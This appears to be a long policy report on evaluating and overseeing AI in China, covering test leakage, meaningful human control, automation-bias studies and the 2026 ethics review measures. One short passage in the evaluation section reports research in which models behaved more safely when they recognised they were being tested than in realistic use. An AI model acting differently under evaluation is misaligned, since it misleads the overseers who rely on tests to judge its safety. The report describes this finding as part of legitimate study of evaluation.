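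Concordia AI began publishing regular monitoring of Chinese and foreign models in late 2025. It combines tests of dangerous abilities, such as in cyberattack and biology, with tests of whether safeguards work. These tests suit the frontier risks for which Concordia AI helped draft thresholds, but they do not measure everyday accuracy. A weak model with poor safeguards can also get the same combined score as a strong model with good ones, so readers need to see the ability and safeguard results separately. As a safety organisation, Concordia AI has a professional interest in people taking these risks seriously. It also works closely with Chinese institutions, which may affect how bluntly it can criticise them.

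The three evaluators used different questions, models and attacks, so their numbers cannot be compared to rank products. CAICT itself complains that institutions in the field do not agree on test methods, data or measures, and that their results are hard to compare.

### Why a good score can mislead

Test questions can leak into training data because companies train large models on vast amounts of text from the internet, where many tests and their answers are available. Suppose 200 of 1,000 medical questions have leaked, and a model answers all of those correctly but only 70% of the others. It scores 76%, which overstates its ability on new questions by six percentage points. The Sichuan standard tells evaluators to look for overlap between test and training data, but an outside evaluator often can't see the training data. A private test set is safer, although a company may learn its contents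 through repeated testing. Outsiders also have to trust the evaluator about its quality.

Test conditions also differ from those in use. Test questions are usually complete and clearly worded, whereas a worried parent may leave out the child's age. A hospital may buy new scanners, or the illness may change. The federation's requirement to monitor accuracy after launch is meant for such cases, but monitoring works only if somebody finds out the right answers. The provider of a screening service soon learns about false alarms, because doctors examine those patients again, but it may not learn about people who were wrongly cleared until they fall seriously ill, if at all. A provider that counts only complaints and corrections will therefore overestimate the service's sensitivity. It could avoid this by having a random sample of cleared people re-examined.

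Models can also distort a score if they recognise that they are being tested, which TC260 already lists as a risk. CAICT cites research in which models with strong reasoning or memory behaved more safely under evaluation than in realistic use. Researchers have tried disguising tests as routine work, or giving a model misleading signs about whether it is in training, under evaluation or in use. These methods help, but testers can't be certain that they have fooled a model.

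The attack tests can be poor. *Evaluating the Evaluators*, a paper on adversarial testing, warns that many assessments compare mismatched models, use unverified attack software, or give some attacks more computing power than others. A weak attack makes a system look more robust than it is, so records should include the attack software and the computing power used, as well as the result. Sichuan asks for the test settings and details of the tools, which would cover much of this if evaluators take the clause seriously.

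Even an excellent test covers only the changes it includes. Sichuan's definition of an adversarial example leaves out alterations that people can plainly see, so a system could resist attacks that fit the definition and still fail when somebody puts a sticker on a road sign. The federation's noise and fault-tolerance tests might catch this failure if the testers think to include such alterations. Training on known attacks can also improve a system's resistance to those attacks without helping it against a different kind.

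The Sichuan association's answer is to keep a library of attacks, add new ones as people discover them and repeat the tests. This shortens the time a known weakness goes unfixed, but it can't protect the first hospital to face a new attack. That hospital will need staff who can recognise that the system is failing and go back to reading the scans themselves.

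## Meaningful human control

Meaningful human control means that people have the knowledge, time, authority and technical means to change what an AI system does, and are accountable for the result. Doctors who can take over when an AI system that reads scans is failing come close to this. A person who has just an off switch has only the technical means.

### Origin in the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate on weapons that select and attack targets without further human action. UNIDIR, the United Nations' disarmament research institute, credits the British organisation Article 36 with coining it, and says campaigners and some governments took it up. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memo to diplomats in Geneva, explains why a human presence isn't enough. Someone who presses a "fire button" whenever a light comes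 on, with no other information, is part of the process but doesn't control it.

The memo's main example is a weapon that already existed. A commander picks an area, and the weapon's sensors search it for an object that matches a set pattern, such as the heat of an armoured vehicle's engine. The weapon strikes the first match, which could be a tractor or a school bus. The commander has some control if the area is small and the search is short, because she can then find out what else is there.

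Article 36 (2016) argued that, in equally complex surroundings, people have less control the longer a machine operates alone and the larger the area it covers. The same seems true of an AI agent that works overnight in a company's email, files and bank account, since nobody can foresee everything it will come across.

Article 36 also listed requirements for control: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information about the aim, the technology and the setting; timely human judgement, with a chance to intervene; and accountability, including for those who make and maintain the system. It admitted that "meaningful" was vague, but said that "appropriate" or "effective" would be just as vague until governments agreed on the details.

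### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) tried to supply the missing theory in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*. They set two conditions, tracking and tracing, and argued that engineers and institutions could design for both.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it and to the relevant facts around it. One way to test this is to change a fact or reason that matters and see whether the behaviour changes to match. A program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies failed the condition, even though it made no mistakes on new pictures. It relied on the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

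The tracing condition requires at least one person who designs, operates or uses the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justly hold her responsible for those effects. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody has both kinds of understanding, so the weapon is not under meaningful human control, even though everyone means well.

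Neither condition requires anyone to act at the moment of harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink. Similarly, a manager who buys an AI system without checking it can be responsible for what it does a year later. Control does not guarantee good conduct, since a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack has control over it.

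Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven don't specify whose reasons a system must track, which makes the tracking condition hard to apply in business. A bank could claim that its lending system tracks human reasons because it responds to the bank's wish for profit. *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI* (Pozzi and Santoni de Sio, 2026) partly answers the question for medicine by counting patients among the people who should have control. It argues that a system can't respond to a patient's reasons if nobody takes her account of her pain seriously, which means that control over the system depends partly on who has power over whom.

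Chinese scholars have taken up the theory too. Wang and Liu (2026), in *How is “Trust” Between Humans and Machines Possible?*, apply both conditions to self-driving cars and medical AI. For tracking, they want medical systems to show how uncertain each output is and which patients the system suits. For tracing, they want records of the training data, the model version and the circumstances of use. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no trials. Zou and Ma (2025), in *Meaningful Human Control in Artificial Intelligence*, call human control a "consensus principle" and discuss the practical dilemmas it raises.

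### The controllability clause of 2021

The science ministry's expert committee addressed human control in Article 3 of its Ethical Norms. Under the heading "controllable and trustworthy", the Chinese text published by the Ministry of Science and Technology gives humans four things:

- full power to make their own decisions (充分自主决策权)
- the right to choose whether to accept a service that AI provides
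- the right to leave an interaction with AI at any time
- the right to suspend (中止) the operation of an AI system at any time.

The stated purpose is to keep AI "under human control" (处于人类控制之下) at all times. The word "meaningful" doesn't appear in the Chinese text, but it does in one of the English versions.

| English version | Power of decision | 中止 | Final phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGORA's *Ethical Norms for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2021) | "full power for decision-making" | suspend | "meaningful human control" |
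| CSET | "fully autonomous decision-making rights" | terminate | "human control" |
| Shen, in *Chinese AI gets ethical guidelines for the first time* | "full decision-making power" | discontinue | "the control of humans" |
| Montreal AI Ethics Institute | "full autonomous decision-making power" | suspend | "human control" |

The word "meaningful" in AGORA's translation probably reflects how some of the drafters understood the clause. AGORA copied the translation from the website of an AI ethics research centre whose director, Zeng Yi, is a committee member. In *China responsible on AI ethical governance*, Zeng (2022) wrote in his own name that AI should remain under "meaningful human control". But the committee didn't put the word in its text, so a reader who has only AGORA's English would think the committee demanded more than it did.

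"Terminate" mistranslates 中止, which means to halt something that may resume. The word for ending something permanently is 终止, which is pronounced the same. The difference matters in practice because a hospital could easily let a nurse suspend a drug-dosing system while someone checks it, but would be unlikely to let her shut it down permanently. AGORA also labels the Norms as proposed and not yet enacted, although Article 25 put them into force on the day of publication.

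It is less clear who holds these rights. The committee gave them to "humans" (人类), a word for people in general, whereas in Article 16 it wrote "users" (用户). If every customer could suspend a bank's system, one customer could stop it for everybody. The sensible reading is that a user may refuse or leave and the organisation running the system may suspend it, but the clause doesn't divide the rights this way. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute called the requirements "extremely burdensome" for companies. That would be true if each user could halt the whole system, but much less so if only the operator could.

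Three of the four items are ways to refuse or stop. They protect someone who already knows something is wrong and is in a position to act on it. The fourth, the power to make one's own decisions, could cover more, but the committee didn't define it. Other articles fill some of the gaps.

| What control needs | Related provisions in the Norms | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Developers improve transparency and explainability (Article 12); suppliers disclose the use of AI and its limits (Article 16) | Whether a person can judge the case in front of her |
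| Time | Suppliers monitor systems and respond promptly to feedback (Article 17) | How long a person has before a decision takes effect |
| Skill | Users learn to operate and maintain AI and handle emergencies (Article 22) | Who pays for the training and checks the result |
| Freedom from pressure | Others respect the right not to use AI (Article 19); vulnerable groups get alternatives as needed (Article 3) | Quotas, penalties for disagreeing with the system, and services with no substitute |

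The committee put the duty to acquire skill on users, and Article 2 defines use as buying and consuming AI as well as operating it. A bank clerk and a bank customer therefore have the same duty to learn, although only the clerk has an employer who could train her. The largest gap is that the guidance does not address freedom from pressure. An employee may have the right to overrule a system and still avoid doing so because her manager counts each disagreement as a delay.

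### Approving, supervising and commanding

People can control an AI system in three ways. They can approve each decision before it takes effect. They can supervise the system while it acts by itself, and intervene if needed. Or they can command its overall use by deciding whether and where to use it, setting its limits, reviewing its results and withdrawing it if necessary.

Scholars of autonomous weapons disagree about what is enough for meaningful human control. Peter Asaro and others insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda thinks commanders can keep control by following proper targeting procedures beforehand. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can exercise control from a distance, but they doubt that commanders now understand such weapons well enough to do so.

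China's newest guidance seems to include more than one form of human control. China Daily reports that under TC260's May 2026 guideline, "the leadership over AI applications" should belong to humans, which is closest to command. TC260 also expects providers to be able to intervene in an emergency.

Suppose a bank's AI system recommends approving or refusing each loan, and an officer must confirm 60 recommendations an hour. She has one minute for each, but a proper check of payslips and bank statements takes ten. If 5% of the recommendations are wrong, she will confirm or correct three bad ones an hour without time to examine any of them properly. She formally approves every decision and can refuse to confirm any of them, but in practice her role is close to that of the person pressing the fire button.

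The arrangement fails both of the philosophers' conditions. An applicant's income may have dropped because she is on maternity leave, which a careful officer would take into account. Tracking fails if the system has no field for this and the officer has no time to notice it, because the decision then stays the same whatever the reason for the drop. Tracing fails if the developers know about the missing field but expect officers to catch such cases, while the officer expects the developers to have thought of them.

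The bank could have her supervise instead. The system would decide by itself, and she would spend ten minutes on any file that looked odd. This is a better use of her time, but an unfair refusal may look ordinary on her screen. By the time she reverses it, the applicant may have lost the flat they wanted to buy.

Under command, by contrast, the head of lending could let the system approve small loans but send every proposed refusal to an officer with enough time to read the file. Monthly figures might show that applicants from one district are refused far more often, a pattern that an officer who sees one file a minute would probably miss. But those figures come too late for someone the bank has just wrongly turned away, so command works best when someone with enough time also hears individual complaints.

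Suppose the only clinic in a rural county takes bookings through an AI system that decides how urgent each case is. The Ethical Norms give a patient the right to refuse the system or leave it at any time, but if she uses that right, she won't see a doctor.

The patient doesn't approve the system's decision about her and can't supervise it. Only the clinic's managers can give her an alternative, such as a telephone line staffed by a nurse. An elderly patient could cite the provision on alternatives for vulnerable groups. A healthy 30-year-old man with a pain that the form doesn't describe would have a weaker case, although Article 19 says others should respect his right not to use AI. The clinic properly respects that right only if he can still get an appointment without using AI.

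### From control to responsibility

Much of the case for human control rests on responsibility. The argument runs as follows:

1. People can fairly blame someone for a harm only if she had control over it, or over an earlier choice that cost her that control.
2. This kind of control requires an understanding of the system and a real chance to change the outcome.
3. When an AI system does serious harm, some person should be open to blame.
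4. The system itself can't be, because it doesn't understand the moral meaning of what it does.
5. So nobody should use AI where it could do serious harm unless at least one person has that understanding and that chance.

The first premise is about blame, which the law doesn't always require. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that strict liability needs only a causal link, while criminal guilt usually needs knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court could make the bank compensate an applicant even if no employee could have prevented the mistake. Someone who cares only about compensation could therefore accept the first two premises and reject the conclusion.

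The second premise means that merely pressing a fire button doesn't count as human control, and that a bank can't create control simply by printing the officer's name on each file.

The third premise is the easiest to doubt, because some harms from AI will be nobody's fault, just as a patient can die even when a careful doctor follows the best evidence. But somebody chose to use the system, and in most cases somebody could have tested it first, so calling a harm an accident is plausible only after those people have shown that they took care.

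Few people reject the fourth premise for present systems. Wang and Liu accept it and conclude that when many people build, supply and use a system, it can happen that no one is held responsible, because each person contributes too little to seem at fault.

Human responsibility for AI is the reason to demand human control, but the argument doesn't work in reverse. Article 3 of the Ethical Norms makes humans the "final responsible party" (最终责任主体) for AI. A company could comply by naming a junior employee, who would then take the blame for a system she can't influence. Wang and Liu borrow a rule from automation research that prevents this: a person's responsibility shouldn't exceed her authority, and her authority shouldn't exceed her ability. Under that rule, the loan officer is responsible for the few files she has time to read, and whoever set the rate of 60 an hour is responsible for the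 rest.

### Over-reliance and lost skill

The argument also assumes that people with the necessary knowledge and authority will use them. Experiments with doctors cast doubt on this.

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 breast scans on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The suggestions were correct for the first 10 scans, which gave the radiologists reason to trust them, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

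| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All of these readers could overrule the system without penalty. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group gave the wrong rating more than half the time when the system's suggestion was wrong. The setting was artificial, because the readers knew that no patient depended on them. Also, 30% of the later suggestions were wrong, which is more than a hospital would tolerate. But it isn't clear that fewer errors would make people more careful. Wang and Liu argue that steady good performance makes users less watchful, so they fail to take over when the system meets a case it can't handle.

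Explaining an AI system's advice doesn't always give people the knowledge they need to control it. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations with 457 American clinicians, who diagnosed written cases of patients with breathing failure. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. Advice from a deliberately biased model lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the advice came with images showing which parts of an X-ray had influenced the model, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level. Some images highlighted areas that had nothing to do with the diagnosis, and the clinicians often failed to take this as a warning.

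Training may not be enough either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), a preprint, reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken a 20-hour course on using AI. Half could consult error-free advice from a chatbot on six cases, while the other half saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the six. The doctors with error-free advice scored 84.9% and the others 73.3%, a gap of 14 points after statistical adjustment. The trial was small and had no group without the course, so it can't show whether the training helped. It does show that trained doctors can still make mistakes by following a chatbot's advice, even when they are free to ignore it.

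Over-reliance may also weaken the skill that people need when they take over. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish clinics in the three months before and the three months after the clinics introduced AI to help spot adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancer. The 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and in 22.4% of 648 patients after.

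A drop of six percentage points is large, but the study doesn't prove that AI caused it. The researchers didn't randomly assign clinics to use AI, and the patients in the two periods may have differed. The total number of colonoscopies, including those done with AI, also rose from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Three months is also a short time for experts to lose a skill. They may instead have become less attentive without the system's prompts, which would be easier to reverse. In either case, a hospital that counts on its doctors to take over from AI should check how well they work with the system switched off.

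There is less evidence from lending. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (Green and Chen, 2019), members of the public used computer predictions to judge loan applicants and criminal defendants. They couldn't reliably assess the accuracy of the predictions or their own accuracy. Trained loan officers might do better. But if the officer in the example caught wrong recommendations as often as the moderately experienced radiologists did, she would miss about 18 of the 24 she received in an eight-hour day.

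People and AI can still work well together. In MASAI, a Swedish trial with about 106,000 women, an AI system sorted breast scans by risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of the scans, and two read those with the highest risk. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Hernström and colleagues reported in 2025 that screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the comparison group. False alarms barely increased, and the radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The trial didn't measure how often readers followed wrong advice, so it doesn't refute Dratsch and colleagues. The lesson is to design the process as these hospitals did, giving more human attention to the riskiest cases instead of asking people to confirm everything at the same speed.

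### Green's objection

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology and public policy, argues that rules on human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies, most of which assume that people can catch a system's mistakes, and concluded that people mostly can't. The policies then give governments a reason to adopt flawed systems, since they can answer any doubt about a system by saying that a human makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the front-line worker rather than on those who bought or built the system.

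The objection applies to the loan officer. If a customer complains that the system is unfair, the bank can say that an officer confirmed the decision. If no officer had confirmed it, the bank would have to defend the system.

One reply is that poor oversight should be improved. MASAI gives this some support, and the bank could plainly spend more than one minute on each file. But it took a large trial to show that the Swedish arrangement worked. Most organisations that promise human oversight have no comparable evidence, so the reply applies only to those that have tested their arrangements.

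Another reply is that human review has value even when it doesn't improve accuracy. A person who has lost her benefits may want somebody to listen to her, and an official can make an exception that no programmer foresaw. This is a good argument for letting people appeal to an official who has the time and authority to hear them, but it does little to justify having an officer the applicant never meets spend a minute on her file.

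Green's proposal is also a form of human control. He wants government agencies to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the oversight they plan. The public should then be able to review and approve the agency's justification. This moves control from approving single decisions to command over the algorithm's overall use, so his objection is strongest against relying on case-by-case approval as a safeguard. Command has its own weakness, because managers who want to save money may judge their own system too kindly, so he adds the public review.

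The 2021 Ethical Norms partly address this problem. Under Article 18, users are to assess an AI product before adopting it, but the committee didn't provide for public review or ask for evidence that human control works. A bank could collect such evidence fairly cheaply by adding files with known errors to the officer's queue and counting how many she catches. If she catches few while reviewing 60 files an hour, the bank should slow the queue or stop claiming that she controls the system.

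## Ethics review before an AI system is released

Before an ethics committee approves a bank's AI lending system, it can ask for the results of tests that check whether loan officers catch the system's wrong recommendations. The 2021 Ethical Norms do not require the bank to show anyone these results. China's current rules for ethics committees are the trial measures on AI ethics review and services (人工智能科技伦理审查与服务办法（试行）). The industry ministry, the Ministry of Science and Technology and eight other departments issued them on 20 March 2026, with immediate effect, and announced them in early April.

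The measures cover AI research and development in China that may create ethical risks for human dignity, public order, life and health, the environment or sustainable development. Review therefore begins well before release, when a developer may have only a plan and some data. The measures may not cover an organisation that only buys a finished product.

Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support*, which includes an unofficial English translation, likens ethics review to the regulation of medicines or medical research. Medical research is the closer comparison, because the review committee usually belongs to the organisation proposing the work.

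### The final text and the 2025 draft

The departments published a draft in August 2025. CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Artificial Intelligence Technology Ethics Management Services* (2026) translates that draft, not the final text, so an applicant who relied on it would get several things wrong.

| Point | Draft, August 2025 | Final text, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Intended use, misuse and abuse | Expected use, with monitoring and early warning |
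| Emergencies | Developers can take timely remedial measures | Developers have a plan |
| Privacy | No heading of its own | One of six headings for review |
| Service centres | No bar on doing both reviews of a project | May not do both the review and the expert re-review |
| Penalties | Names one law, on scientific and technological progress | Adds the cybersecurity, data security and personal information laws |

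The change to the risk assessment is the most worrying. A company that builds a voice-cloning tool for film dubbing could describe the risks of dubbing and leave out fraud. A committee may still ask about fraud, but the applicant no longer has an explicit duty to raise it.

The Geopolitechs English translation of the final text lists "approval after modification" among the possible decisions, but the Chinese (修改后再审) means that the committee reviews the project again after the applicant has revised it. An applicant who relied on the translation might revise the project and start work without the second review.

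### How a review runs

Universities, research institutes, hospitals and companies are responsible for reviewing their own AI work. For many details, the departments refer to the general rules of 2023, translated in CSET's *(Trial) Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Reviews* (2025). Under those rules, an organisation working in AI must have an ethics committee if its research involves ethically sensitive areas. An organisation that has no committee, or whose committee can't handle the case, hires a service centre. A developer who doesn't belong to an organisation must also use a service centre. Local authorities or ministries may set up these centres at suitable institutions.

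A committee has at least seven members, including some from outside the organisation, and needs experts in AI technology, its applications, ethics and law. At least five must attend a meeting, and two-thirds of those present must support a decision. Advisers may speak but not vote.

The applicant submits three things:

- a plan that covers the aims, funding, staff, algorithms, data sources, test methods, expected products and intended users
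- an assessment of the ethical risks, with measures to monitor and control them and a plan for emergencies
- a signed promise to follow the rules on ethics and research integrity.

The plan has to include test methods, but it doesn't have to include test results. That makes sense for a project that hasn't started, but it means a committee could approve a system before anyone knows how well it works.

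The committee has 30 days from accepting the application to approve it, call for revision and another review, or refuse it. It may extend the deadline for complex cases. An applicant who objects has three working days to appeal to the same committee, which must decide again within seven working days if the grounds are good.

Two committee members can review a project under a simplified procedure if its risks are no greater than those of daily life, or if it makes a small change to an approved plan without worsening the balance of risk and benefit. The project goes to a full committee meeting if either member has doubts or they disagree.

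After approval, the developer must report changes in risk, and the committee normally reviews the project again at least every 12 months. It can suspend or end the project if necessary.

In a public emergency, such as an epidemic, the committee should normally finish its review within 72 hours. If the project also needs expert re-review, the committee's part should take no more than 36 hours. Under the 2023 rules, the 72 hours include the experts' time, and no one may use an emergency as an excuse for lower standards.

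SESEC's *China Issues New Regulations on AI Ethics Review for Responsible Development* points out that the measures contain no penalties of their own. The authorities therefore have to rely on other laws. The 2023 rules list the main violations, including starting without approval, exceeding what the committee approved and faking documents. Committee members can also be liable for favouritism or neglect of duty. The organisation normally investigates first, but a higher authority investigates if the organisation or its head is under suspicion.

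### What the committee asks about control

The committee examines human well-being, fairness, controllability and trustworthiness, transparency, traceability and privacy. Under "controllability and trustworthiness" (可控可信), it checks four things. The departments didn't suggest evidence for any of them, but an applicant could offer the following.

| What the committee checks | Evidence that could answer | What remains a judgement |
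|---|---|---|
| The system copes with open environments, extreme situations and interference | Error rates on incomplete, unusual and altered inputs | Which conditions to test, and how large a drop is acceptable |
| Users can control, guide and intervene in its basic operation | Timed trials in which staff correct or stop it | Whether the trial resembles a busy day |
| The developer has a plan for continuous monitoring | The figures it will track, the level that triggers action, and who must act | Whether those figures would reveal the harm that matters most |
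| The developer has a plan for emergencies | A drill that measures how long staff take to work without the system | Whether the plan covers the likeliest failures |

Robustness and the speed of intervention can be measured. A committee can easily see whether a plan exists, but it needs a drill to find out whether the plan works. The draft's wording was better on this point because it was about the ability to correct problems.

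The departments didn't define trustworthiness separately. Some of the best evidence for it comes from the review of traceability, where the committee asks whether logs record enough about the data, the model and the system. The committee could pick 50 past decisions at random and ask the developer to explain each one from the logs. If the developer can explain only 30, the logs are inadequate.

Testers can partly measure fairness by comparing error rates for men and women or for rural and urban patients. But no test can show whether a project has social value or whether its benefits justify its risks.

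The measures also set no pass mark. One committee could accept a system that fails on 10% of incomplete inputs while another refuses it, and both could have followed the rules. This matters more when several organisations work on a project together, because they may recognise one another's reviews, and the most lenient committee could then decide for all of them.

### The three classes that go to outside experts

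Three classes of project need an expert re-review after the committee has approved them:

- human-machine fusion systems that strongly affect behaviour, emotions, or life and health
- models, applications and systems able to mobilise public opinion or guide social consciousness
- highly autonomous decision systems for settings where safety or health is at risk.

All three were already on the 2023 list, alongside four kinds of biological and medical research.

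The boundaries of these categories are unclear. A brain implant that adjusts a patient's mood is plainly a human-machine fusion system. A companion chatbot can affect emotions just as strongly, but it is doubtful whether it is "fused" with its user. SESEC omits the word "fusion" when it describes this class, so its description would cover the chatbot.

The class on public opinion depends on what a system could do, whatever its purpose. It clearly includes a news recommendation system used by millions, and probably a general chatbot, since it can write political messages. But the departments set no minimum number of users, so a student's prototype with the same ability might also count.

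The term "highly autonomous" is hard to apply to decision systems. Software that adjusts an insulin pump by itself qualifies. If a nurse has to confirm each dose, the developer may argue that the software only advises her, even if she confirms nearly every dose it proposes.

A provincial department organises the expert re-review for most applicants, while ministries organise it for companies owned by the central government and institutions directly under central bodies. The panel has at least five experts, who must declare any interest in the project, and nobody from the original committee may take part. The experts check whether the committee's opinion complied with the rules and was reasonable, and they may question the committee and the developers. They can only approve or disapprove, and either decision needs the votes of two-thirds of the whole panel. The applicant should hear the result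 within 30 days, and the original committee then makes the final decision based on the experts' opinion.

Listed projects get a follow-up review at least every six months. The organisation must also enter them in a national register within 30 days of approval and report on them each year.

One large exception lets a project skip the re-review if regulators already require it to register, file or obtain approval, and check ethics as part of that process. The departments said this can apply to generative AI, recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis (which includes deepfakes). Many systems able to sway public opinion use one of these techniques, so outside experts may review fewer of them than the list suggests. The exception avoids duplicate work, but it relies on the other regulator to check ethics well.

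### A hospital triage service

Suppose a city hospital and a software company develop a system that ranks emergency patients by urgency. It uses their symptoms, pulse, blood pressure and other measurements to place them in the queue. The hospital sees 300 emergency patients a day, of whom 24 are urgent. All figures in this example are invented.

The project needs a review because it affects life and health. The hospital already has an ethics committee for medical research, but no member knows much about AI. Liu Junrong of Guangzhou Medical University calls this a common weakness. In Zhang Fan's *AI与伦理* (2026), he says that ethics committees vary widely in ability and that a committee without the right expert should at least hire an independent adviser. An adviser isn't enough for an AI project, because the committee must include an AI expert. The hospital could send the project to a service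 centre, but it chooses to appoint an AI expert to its committee.

**The application.** The developers have tested a prototype on the records of 5,000 past patients, 400 of them urgent. It recognised 380 of the 400, or 95%. The committee asks for a breakdown by age, which shows that the prototype recognised only 48 (80%) of the 60 urgent patients over 80. When the testers removed one measurement from each record, the prototype recognised 352 of the 400, or 88%.

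The committee also wants to know whether nurses can correct the system. In a simulated shift with 20 deliberately wrong rankings, the nurses corrected 11. They did better in a drill in which the system stopped, returning to manual triage four minutes later.

The committee tells the developers to revise the project and return. In the revised project, everyone over 80 and anyone with a missing measurement goes straight to a nurse, and nurses have more time with patients whom the system ranks as not urgent. In a second simulation, the nurses correct 17 of the 20 wrong rankings.

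On the test figures, the revised system would still misrank an urgent patient about once every two days before any nurse checked. Whether that is acceptable depends on how often nurses working alone make the same mistake. The system is probably worth having if they misrank two urgent patients a day, but it is hard to justify if they hardly ever do. The committee should therefore ask for a record of the nurses' errors, although that isn't on the departments' list of application materials. Suppose the record shows that the system would help, and four of the five members present vote to approve it.

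The hospital's managers say the project doesn't need a re-review by outside experts because a nurse can change any ranking. But the nurses missed nearly half the errors in the first simulation and some in the second, so in practice the system sometimes decides alone. The committee puts the project on the list for re-review. The province's experts then ask why the committee accepted a test on past records, when patients in a real queue may get worse while they wait. The committee answers that nurses will check waiting patients every 20 minutes, and the experts approve the project.

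After approval, the hospital registers the project, and the committee looks at it again within six months. It reviews the cases of patients who collapsed in the waiting room or returned within two days, as well as the nurses' corrections. If the hospital later wants to use the system for children, whose normal pulse is different, it must report the change. The committee would probably consider that a major change in risk, requiring a new review and re-review.

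A patient can't appeal the approval. Under the 2023 rules, she can report a violation to the hospital or the authorities, but if a system ranks her wrongly after a proper review, there may be no violation to report.

### The pilot programme

The industry ministry announced a trial of the new ethics review arrangements on 9 May 2026. The trial was to run from 1 June to 30 November in provinces with national pilot zones for AI, according to MLex's *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026). Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026) gives algorithmic discrimination and emotional dependence as examples of the risks that prompted the trial.

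SESEC's *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* describes the pilot's tasks. Each province nominated one or two cities, which were to help organisations set up committees, build service centres and review real projects. Provincial authorities were to hold at least three expert re-reviews during the pilot. The programme was also to produce more than five standards and a database of risk cases. MIIT planned to check progress monthly.

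Three re-reviews can reveal a confusing form or a deadline that is too short, but they are too few to show whether experts in different provinces would judge the same system alike. Standards based on so few cases could also entrench early habits before anyone knows whether they work.

Vice-minister Xin Guobin spoke about the ministry's AI work at a press conference on 26 August. Beijing News reported from the conference that the ministry was organising reviews in several cities, but did not give the number of projects approved, changed or refused. The cities were to submit summary reports after the pilot ended.

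The ministry promised successful regions publicity, favourable policies and funding, so a city has a reason to describe many smooth reviews in those reports. A case where a committee refused a project or stopped one halfway would be better evidence that the process works.

### Whether a company can review itself

A company's ethics committee depends on the company for its staff, office and budget. An engineer who votes against a product may later need a promotion from the manager who wanted it. The most serious weakness is that the committee also decides whether a project belongs on the list for expert re-review, so a committee under pressure can both approve a project and keep it from outside reviewers.

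The departments did provide safeguards. Organisations must ensure that their committees work independently, members with conflicts of interest must declare them and step aside, and some members must come from outside the organisation. Under the two-thirds rule, two members of a five-person committee can block an approval, but a single outsider can't, and the rules set no minimum number of outsiders. The attendance rule in the AI measures seems to be about which kinds of expertise are present, so a meeting might go ahead without any outsiders.

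No seat is reserved for the people the system will affect, either. In Zhang Fan's article, the medical historian Zhang Daqing says that older people and others with few digital skills are often excluded from making the rules for medical AI and from holding anyone to account. They would be among the first to notice if a triage machine failed to recognize dialect.

Service centres are more independent of the developer, but they may have an interest in pleasing clients. The departments didn't say whether a company refused by one centre may apply to another, though they barred a centre from re-reviewing a project it had already reviewed.

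There is still a good case for starting the review inside the company. Its committee can question the programmers and see the data early, when changes are easier to make. Small firms would also struggle to pay for a full outside review of every project. *Ethical oversight aims at AI for common good* (2026), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, argues that the support services in the measures will lower compliance costs, particularly for small and medium-sized firms.

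Internal review is therefore a sensible way to find faults that the company is willing to fix. It is much less reliable when the company should abandon a product on which it has already spent a great deal. The simplest improvement would be to let the provincial authority, rather than the company's committee, decide whether the list covers a doubtful case.

The other danger is that approval becomes routine. A committee with 40 projects on the agenda of a two-hour meeting has three minutes for each, and may only have time to notice whether the paperwork is well written. Liu warns against compliance in form only, and adds that recognising another organisation's review doesn't mean skipping review. Experts at a Shanghai forum in late 2026 similarly called for oversight throughout a system's life instead of a single compliance exercise, according to Global Times' *Trustworthiness key battleground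 in next phase of AI devt*.

The main ways to address this are follow-up reviews and the power to suspend a project. They help only if the committee looks at new evidence, such as the triage patients who returned within two days, as well as the developer's account of its progress. Training may also help. A national society for science and technology ethics, founded in Shanghai in November 2026, plans to work on standards and education, according to WAM's *China establishes national sci-tech ethics society to promote responsible innovation* (2026).

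Organisations already have to send the national register a yearly report on their ethics committee's work. The authorities could ask them to include the number of projects the committee approved unchanged, sent back or refused. They could then have outside reviewers check a random sample of the approved files, starting with the committees that approved everything.

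## Launch tests for generative AI services

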